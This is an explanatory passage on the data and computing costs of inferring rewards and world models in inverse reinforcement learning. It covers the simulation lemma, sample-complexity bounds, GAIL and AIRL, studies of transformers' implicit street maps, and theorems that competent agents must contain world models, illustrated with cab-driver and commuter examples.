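Suppose a cab driver earns 1 unit a day until the cab breaks down for good, which has a 1% chance of happening each day. An observer's world model leaves out breakdowns. With a discount factor of 0.9, the driver's expected discounted earnings are about 9.2, but the observer calculates 10. With a discount factor of 0.99, they are about 50, but the observer calculates 100. The model's one-step error is the same in both cases, but it leads to a larger overestimate when later days count for more.

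The general rule is called the simulation lemma. Let rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, and let $\Delta$ be the largest total difference between the true and the modelled probabilities of an action's outcomes. If $V_\pi$ is the true value of a policy and $\hat V_\pi$ is its value in the world model, then

$$|V_\pi(s) - \hat V_\pi(s)| \;\le\; \frac{\beta\,\Delta\,R_{\max}}{2(1-\beta)^2}$$

The proof subtracts one Bellman equation from the other, which cancels the rewards and leaves two sources of error. The world model assigns the wrong probabilities to the next states, which adds at most $\beta\Delta/2$ times the range of possible values, $R_{\max}/(1-\beta)$. The values computed from the model for those states are also wrong, which adds at most $\beta E$, where $E$ is the largest value error anywhere. Therefore $E \le \beta E + \beta\Delta R_{\max}/[2(1-\beta)]$, and solving for $E$ gives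 the lemma.

For the cab, $\Delta$ is 0.02, because the model's probability of breakdown is 1 percentage point too low and its probability of survival is 1 percentage point too high. When $\beta = 0.9$, the lemma bounds the error at 0.9, close to the actual error of 0.8. When $\beta = 0.99$, the bound is 99 on a scale from 0 to 100, so it guarantees almost nothing.

### Half a billion samples

Estimating a probability to within $\Delta$ takes about $1/\Delta^2$ tries. Combining this with the simulation lemma overstates the data needed, because the lemma lets every error push the same way, whereas random sampling errors partly cancel. Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar, Rémi Munos and Hilbert Kappen worked out the right figure in 2013. To find the best achievable values to within $\varepsilon$, with rewards between 0 and 1, an observer needs about

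$$N \approx \frac{|S|\,|A|}{(1-\beta)^3\,\varepsilon^2}$$

samples, ignoring constants and logarithms. Here $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. Some environments really do need about this many, however clever the method.

With 1,000 states, 5 actions and an allowed error of 1% of the range of values, the figures are as follows.

| Discount factor | Range of values | Allowed error | Samples needed | Samples per action in each state |
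|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 to 10 | 0.1 | 500 million | 100,000 |
| 0.99 | 0 to 100 | 1 | 5 billion | 1 million |

A person who made one decision a minute, day and night, would take about 950 years to produce the smaller number.

Even this formula is optimistic for inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), because it assumes the reward is already known. In 2023, Alberto Maria Metelli, Filippo Lazzati and Marcello Restelli proved that, for problems with a fixed number of steps, finding every reward that fits a person's behaviour takes roughly $|S|$ times as much data in the worst case. With 1,000 states, that is about a thousand times as much.

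### The curse of dimensionality

A thousand states is also very few. A city with ten main roads, each with ten possible levels of traffic, has ten billion possible traffic states, and an eleventh road raises that to a hundred billion. Richard Bellman called this growth the curse of dimensionality.

It affects computing as well as data. Rawat and Rust cite a 1989 proof by Chow and Tsitsiklis about problems with $d_s$ continuous state variables and $d_c$ continuous choice variables. In the worst case, the number of arithmetic operations needed to solve such a problem grows at least as fast as

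$$\left[\frac{1}{(1-\beta)\,\varepsilon}\right]^{2d_s+d_c}$$

Halving the error takes 128 times as much computing with three state variables and one choice variable, and 8,192 times as much with six state variables. This holds even for someone who knows the dynamics exactly.

Researchers usually reduce the amount of data needed by assuming some structure. Rust cut the world model for Harold Zurcher's buses from about 16,000 probabilities to three for each group of buses by assuming that the distance a bus covers in a month doesn't depend on its odometer reading. Estimating a 30% probability from all 8,156 monthly observations would give a standard error of half a percentage point. If the same observations were spread evenly over 90 odometer bins and two actions, each combination would have 45 observations and a standard error of about 7 points.

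Learning how traffic changes on the ten roads becomes manageable in the same way if each road's traffic changes independently of the others. The observer then has about 900 probabilities to learn for the whole city. But an accident on one road sends cars onto the next, and a model that assumes independence can't represent this, however much data the observer collects.

Neural networks can exploit structure that nobody has written down. A network with a modest number of parameters can replace a huge table of values, and training adjusts the parameters until the values nearly satisfy the Bellman equation. Those values can still be far from correct. If every value is 100 too high and $\beta = 0.99$, the two sides of the equation differ by only 1. This error is harmless because adding the same amount everywhere doesn't change any choice, but errors that differ between states can change choices,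 and the general bound on those errors is just as loose. Rawat and Rust say there is no formal proof that neural networks break the curse. They base their optimism on successes such as AlphaZero, which had the rules of chess and could play itself as many times as needed.

Networks also need a great deal of data of the right kind. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) used more than 10 million recorded interactions to train language models to predict how seven kinds of digital environment respond, including command-line terminals, websites and Android phones. Software is an easy case, because a computer can log each action exactly and restart from the same state. Zhu distinguishes such action-labelled records from passive observations like video, which is plentiful but shows only how things change. For example, a traffic camera shows that cars left the highway, but not which drivers chose to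 leave and which had to.

### People rarely show what happens after actions they avoid

The sample counts above assume that someone can try every action in every state, but an observer sees only the results of the actions people choose. For the driver with the nearly empty tank, stopping is worth −5 minutes and driving past about −12.4. A driver who planned perfectly would always stop, so the observer would never see a breakdown. If the noise scale is 1 minute, the driver goes past the station about once in every 1,600 times the tank is low, and breaks down about once in every 6,400. To see 100 breakdowns, an observer would have to watch about 640,000 such occasions.

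This gap matters because the risk of a breakdown is the reason the driver stops. The few drivers who do go past may also be unusual. If most of them carry spare petrol, they break down less often than others would, so the observer will underestimate the risk.

Lazzati, Mirco Mutti and Metelli analysed IRL from a fixed record in 2024. They look for the set of rewards that explain the behaviour under every world model consistent with the record, and the larger set that explain it under at least one. Suppose no recorded driver has gone past the station. A driver who hates driving more than 5 minutes past it would stop whatever the risk of a breakdown, so that reward belongs to both sets. A driver who minds only breakdowns would stop only if the risk were high enough, so that reward belongs to the larger set alone. Watching another thousand drivers stop would not make the two sets any more alike.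 The observer needs to see what happens to someone who doesn't stop, or to get the breakdown rate from another source, such as a motoring organisation.

Rawat and Rust cite Zeng and colleagues for the warning that limited coverage can compound errors in the reward. To limit these errors, Zeng and colleagues estimate a world model from the record and then assume a planner who is penalised for actions whose outcomes the model can't predict well. They prove guarantees for the inferred reward and report better results than earlier methods on simulated robots. With people, though, the penalty can reflect the observer's ignorance rather than the person's. The driver may know exactly how likely a breakdown is, even if the observer has no idea. An observer who attributes the driver's behaviour to caution about uncertain outcomes will then infer too weak a dislike of breakdowns.

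Limited data is also a problem when an observer compares environments. Rolland and colleagues' rank condition assumes unlimited data. Rawat and Rust report that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) show the condition isn't enough with finite data, because the error in the inferred reward depends on how different the environments are.

In the commuter example, suppose the observer knows how often the commuter expects a jam and wants to infer how long he thinks a jam delays him, which is 30 minutes. After 1,000 mornings in each of two environments, with a noise scale of 5 minutes, the observer knows the gap in value between the roads to within about half a minute in each. Suppose also that the chance of a jam is one in six in the first environment. The rank condition is met whether the chance in the second is one percentage point higher or 50 points higher, but the standard error of the estimated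 delay is about 50 minutes with the one-point difference and about 1 minute with the 50-point difference.

### Inferring a reward without estimating the dynamics

Several methods try to avoid the cost of a world model altogether. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016, a program learns to visit the same states and take the same actions as a person. Let $d_E(s,a)$ be the discounted number of times that the person is expected to be in state $s$ and take action $a$, and let $d_\pi(s,a)$ be the same count for the program. A classifier learns to tell the person's behaviour from the program's, and the best possible classifier gives each pair the score

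$$D(s,a) = \frac{d_E(s,a)}{d_E(s,a) + d_\pi(s,a)}$$

The program treats $\log D$ as its reward and changes its policy to increase it. If the person does something nine times as often as the program does, $D$ is 0.9 and the reward is −0.1. If the program does it nine times as often as the person does, $D$ is 0.1 and the reward is −2.3. The program therefore comes to act more like the person. Once the two match, $D$ is 0.5 for everything they do, so the reward is the same everywhere and carries no information about what the person wants.

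GAIL doesn't need an explicit world model, but the program has to act in an environment while it learns. For a robot, that environment is usually a simulator, which is a world model that somebody has already built.

Adversarial IRL (AIRL), due to Justin Fu and colleagues, tries to recover a reward that is still useful afterwards. It splits the classifier's evidence into a reward $g$ and a shaping term built from a function $h$:

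$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \beta h(s') - h(s), \qquad D = \frac{e^{f}}{e^{f} + \pi(a|s)}$$

When the program matches the person, $D$ is 0.5, so $e^f$ must equal $\pi(a|s)$. If the noise scale is 1 and each action has only one possible outcome, the logarithm of a softmax policy is $r(s) + \beta V(s') - V(s)$. Matching this to $f$ gives $g = r$ and $h = V$, up to constants. The values are specific to the old environment, so the observer discards $h$ and keeps $g$.

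This explains why the simulated robot with two disabled legs could learn to crawl with AIRL's reward but not with GAIL's. GAIL's reward favoured the positions that the healthy robot had passed through. The disabled robot could no longer reach most of them, and any new way of moving scored badly because it differed from the original. AIRL's reward could still favour moving forward, whatever movements the robot used.

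If the reward may also depend on the action, a change in $g$ can cancel a change in $h$, so the split is no longer unique. Peter Lee and colleagues make it unique again with their anchor for readers of serial fiction and a fixed value for having quit. Their study also shows why the method appeals to economists. A reader deciding whether to pay for the next chapter must have some idea of what will be in it, but nobody knows how to write down a probability distribution over chapters. The method instead uses the chapter that actually came next. This assumes that readers have rational expectations about the plot, which is strange because they read partly to be surprised.

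Karun Adusumilli and Dita Eckardt (2025) use temporal differences instead. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as left turns, and estimate how many of each feature lie ahead after each action. For example, if this step has one left turn, the estimate for the next recorded step is 3, and $\beta$ is 0.9, the estimate for this step should move towards $1 + 0.9 \times 3 = 3.7$. Repeating this update over the record gives the expected future features, so the observer doesn't need to estimate the transition probabilities. They then find the weights that best explain the person's decisions under softmax choice, and correct for noise in the earlier stages. Rust's nested method makes better use of the data if the observer knows the form of the dynamics, but the temporal-difference method does better when the dynamics are complicated enough to need a rich model.

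Single recorded transitions can mislead a method that uses them to check the Bellman equation. Suppose an action has no immediate reward and leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth 10. With $\beta = 0.9$, its correct value is 4.5. Each transition shows only one outcome, so the correct value looks 4.5 too high half the time and 4.5 too low the other half, for an average squared error of 20.25. A network could reduce this error to zero by wrongly valuing both states at 5.

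GLADIUS, a method by Enoch Kang and colleagues (2025), prevents this by training a second network to predict the average value of the next state. The observer can then subtract the part of the error that comes from chance. The reward for an action is its value minus the discounted prediction of the second network, with one action's reward in each state fixed in advance. Kang and colleagues prove that the error shrinks in proportion to the number of training steps and the number of observations, provided the networks can represent the right answer. They also point out that methods like GAIL check the Bellman equation only where the person went, which leaves the values of other actions undetermined. Under softmax choice, people eventually try every action, but this can take a long time, as it does for the driver with the low tank.

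Rawat and Rust conclude that all of these methods still require a world model to make predictions when the environment's dynamics change, because the observer has to work out where actions will lead under conditions nobody has recorded. They add that a self-driving car with a perfectly inferred reward would still drive badly if its developers trained it in a poor simulation of the road.

### Good directions from an incoherent map

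A system can navigate well without an accurate map. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. The networks gave legal directions to new destinations nearly every time. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map that those directions implied, it contained streets that don't exist, some of them running over others at impossible angles.

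The bad map had little effect until the researchers closed some streets. Closing 1% of the streets cut one network's success rate from nearly 100% to 67%. Networks trained on random wandering learned more accurate maps than those trained on efficient routes. This is probably the coverage problem again, since a wanderer goes down streets that a cab driver would avoid.

A 2025 follow-up by Vafa and colleagues, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, reported a similar result in physics. A network trained on planetary orbits predicted the planets' future positions well. When the researchers trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its answers implied a law of gravity that made no sense and changed from one sample to another.

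These networks show that success on familiar tasks is weak evidence of a coherent world model. Likewise, driving to work without trouble every day is weak evidence that a person has one. The networks were built for the purpose, so they don't show that every AI system has an incoherent world model.

### What competence at many goals implies

Richens and colleagues prove that competence becomes strong evidence of a world model when the goals are varied and long enough. Their proof in effect offers the agent a series of bets. Suppose a commuter has to drive down the highway 25 times, and before starting he must commit to one of two goals, meeting at most $k$ jams or meeting more than $k$. He can't influence the jams, so a competent commuter commits to whichever goal he is more likely to achieve.

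If the highway jams one morning in six, "more than $k$" is the better bet for $k$ up to 3, and "at most $k$" is better from 4 onwards. An observer who sees him switch at 4 can estimate the chance of a jam as $4/25$, or 16%, without looking at the highway. The same method works for any transition, provided the agent can always get back to the starting state and try again.

Real agents sometimes choose the wrong bet. Let $\delta$ be the failure rate, meaning that the agent's chance of achieving any goal is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Let $n$ be the greatest depth of goal for which this holds, where depth is the number of steps that have to happen in order. If $p$ is the true probability of a transition and $\hat p$ is the estimate from the agent's choices, then

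$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Each repetition of a transition takes two steps and the opening commitment takes one, so 25 repetitions make a goal of depth 51. For a perfect agent and a transition with a 50% chance, the bound is $\sqrt{0.5/50}$, or 0.1. It rises to 0.14 if the agent is only half as successful as it could be. For a perfect agent and a transition with a 1% chance, the bound is about 0.02, twice the transition's probability.

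Rare events are hard to detect. Even a perfect agent would immediately bet that a 1% event will not happen in 25 trials, because the chance that it will not is 78%. It would make the same bet for any event with a probability below about 2.7%, including an impossible one. To reveal whether someone thinks that one flight in 100,000 crashes, the bet would have to cover about 69,000 flights. Competence at ordinary tasks is therefore almost no evidence that someone judges small risks of disaster correctly, and errors about those risks distort the inferred reward most.

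How far ahead an agent's goals reach also matters. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be perfect at goals that depend only on the next step without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities of different outcomes. For example, a commuter who wants only to avoid a jam this morning has to know which road is less likely to be jammed, but not by how much.

The researchers also tested the method on simulated agents in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem did not guarantee accurate world models. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and were more accurate for agents that could handle deeper goals.

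### Partial knowledge and partial observation

Work in 2026 relaxed the theorem's assumptions in different ways. Nayebi's *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) requires only that an agent do well on average, rather than at every goal, and allows it to choose at random. The average error in the recovered probabilities then grows in proportion to the agent's average regret.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, argue that no real agent is competent everywhere. They prove that if an agent's choices depend only on its present state and goal, and it is anything short of perfect, then for any failure rate below 100% some sufficiently deep goal will exceed it. They therefore ask what an agent knows about one transition at a time. Their bets are between exactly $r$ successes and exactly $r+1$, and the larger number is the better bet when $p$ exceeds $(r+1)/(n+1)$, where $n$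 is now the number of trials. For transitions that pass their test, the error is at most

$$\frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,p(1-p)$$

With 25 trials and a perfect agent, this is about 0.02. With a failure rate of 10% and a transition that has a 50% chance, it is about 0.055. Because the test compares the agent's choices with the true probability, an observer can use it to confirm that an agent understands something the observer already knows, but not to learn something new. This picture fits people better than the original theorem does. A cab driver may know one district perfectly and another hardly at all, and the gaps in the second don't make their knowledge of the first less reliable.

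Richens and colleagues also assumed that the agent sees the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops this assumption and allows the agent to choose randomly, provided that its failure rate is below one half, which an agent could achieve by tossing a coin for every bet. The bound is somewhat looser, at about 0.18 instead of 0.1 for a perfect agent, 25 repetitions and a transition probability of 50%.

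This seems to conflict with Nayebi, who finds that low regret under partial observation does not reveal the transition probabilities. To do well, an agent must remember enough to distinguish pasts that lead to different futures, but different hidden dynamics can produce the same observations. The two results differ because they use different goals. Cifuentes states goals in terms of the true state, so an agent can achieve one without noticing. The best policy in the proof makes one informed bet at the start and then wanders at random until the goal is met, which works only because there is no penalty for delay. Cifuentes points out that if goals were stated in terms of what the agent can observe, the agent might not need to know the underlying dynamics. People's goals are mostly about things they can observe, so Nayebi's result is probably the better guide to people.

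Cifuentes also shows that much simpler bets are enough for an agent that sees the whole state and doesn't choose at random. An observer could ask the commuter whether he would rather bet on a jam tomorrow or on a run of clear mornings. If he would rather bet on nine clear mornings than on a jam, but on a jam than on ten clear mornings, the observer can infer that he puts the chance of a jam between 16.5% and 17.6%.

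### Do people meet the assumptions?

In many familiar settings, people would fail some of the bets. Examples are the uninstructed volunteers studied by Castro-Rodrigues and Akam, who mostly chose without a world model, and the tennis players studied by Anderson and colleagues, who misjudged their own serves. For both groups, the theorem gives a weak guarantee or none.

People may also bet badly for reasons unrelated to their world models. The commuter might know how often the highway jams but be unable to work out the odds of more than four jams in 25 trips. Richens and colleagues accept that their method can miss knowledge an agent has but fails to use. Their version of the theorem for subjective world models doesn't require the commuter to be right about the jams, but he still has to do the arithmetic. The Allais paradox suggests that many people's choices between gambles aren't as consistent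 as this version requires.

The number of questions is another obstacle. With 1,000 states and 5 actions, there are 5 million transition probabilities, and 25 bets on each would make 125 million questions. A computer program can answer that many, so the method is promising for AI systems, but a person can answer only a few dozen. An observer would have to ask only about the transitions that most affect the inferred reward, such as the chance that a low tank leads to a breakdown, and take the rest of the world model from other records.
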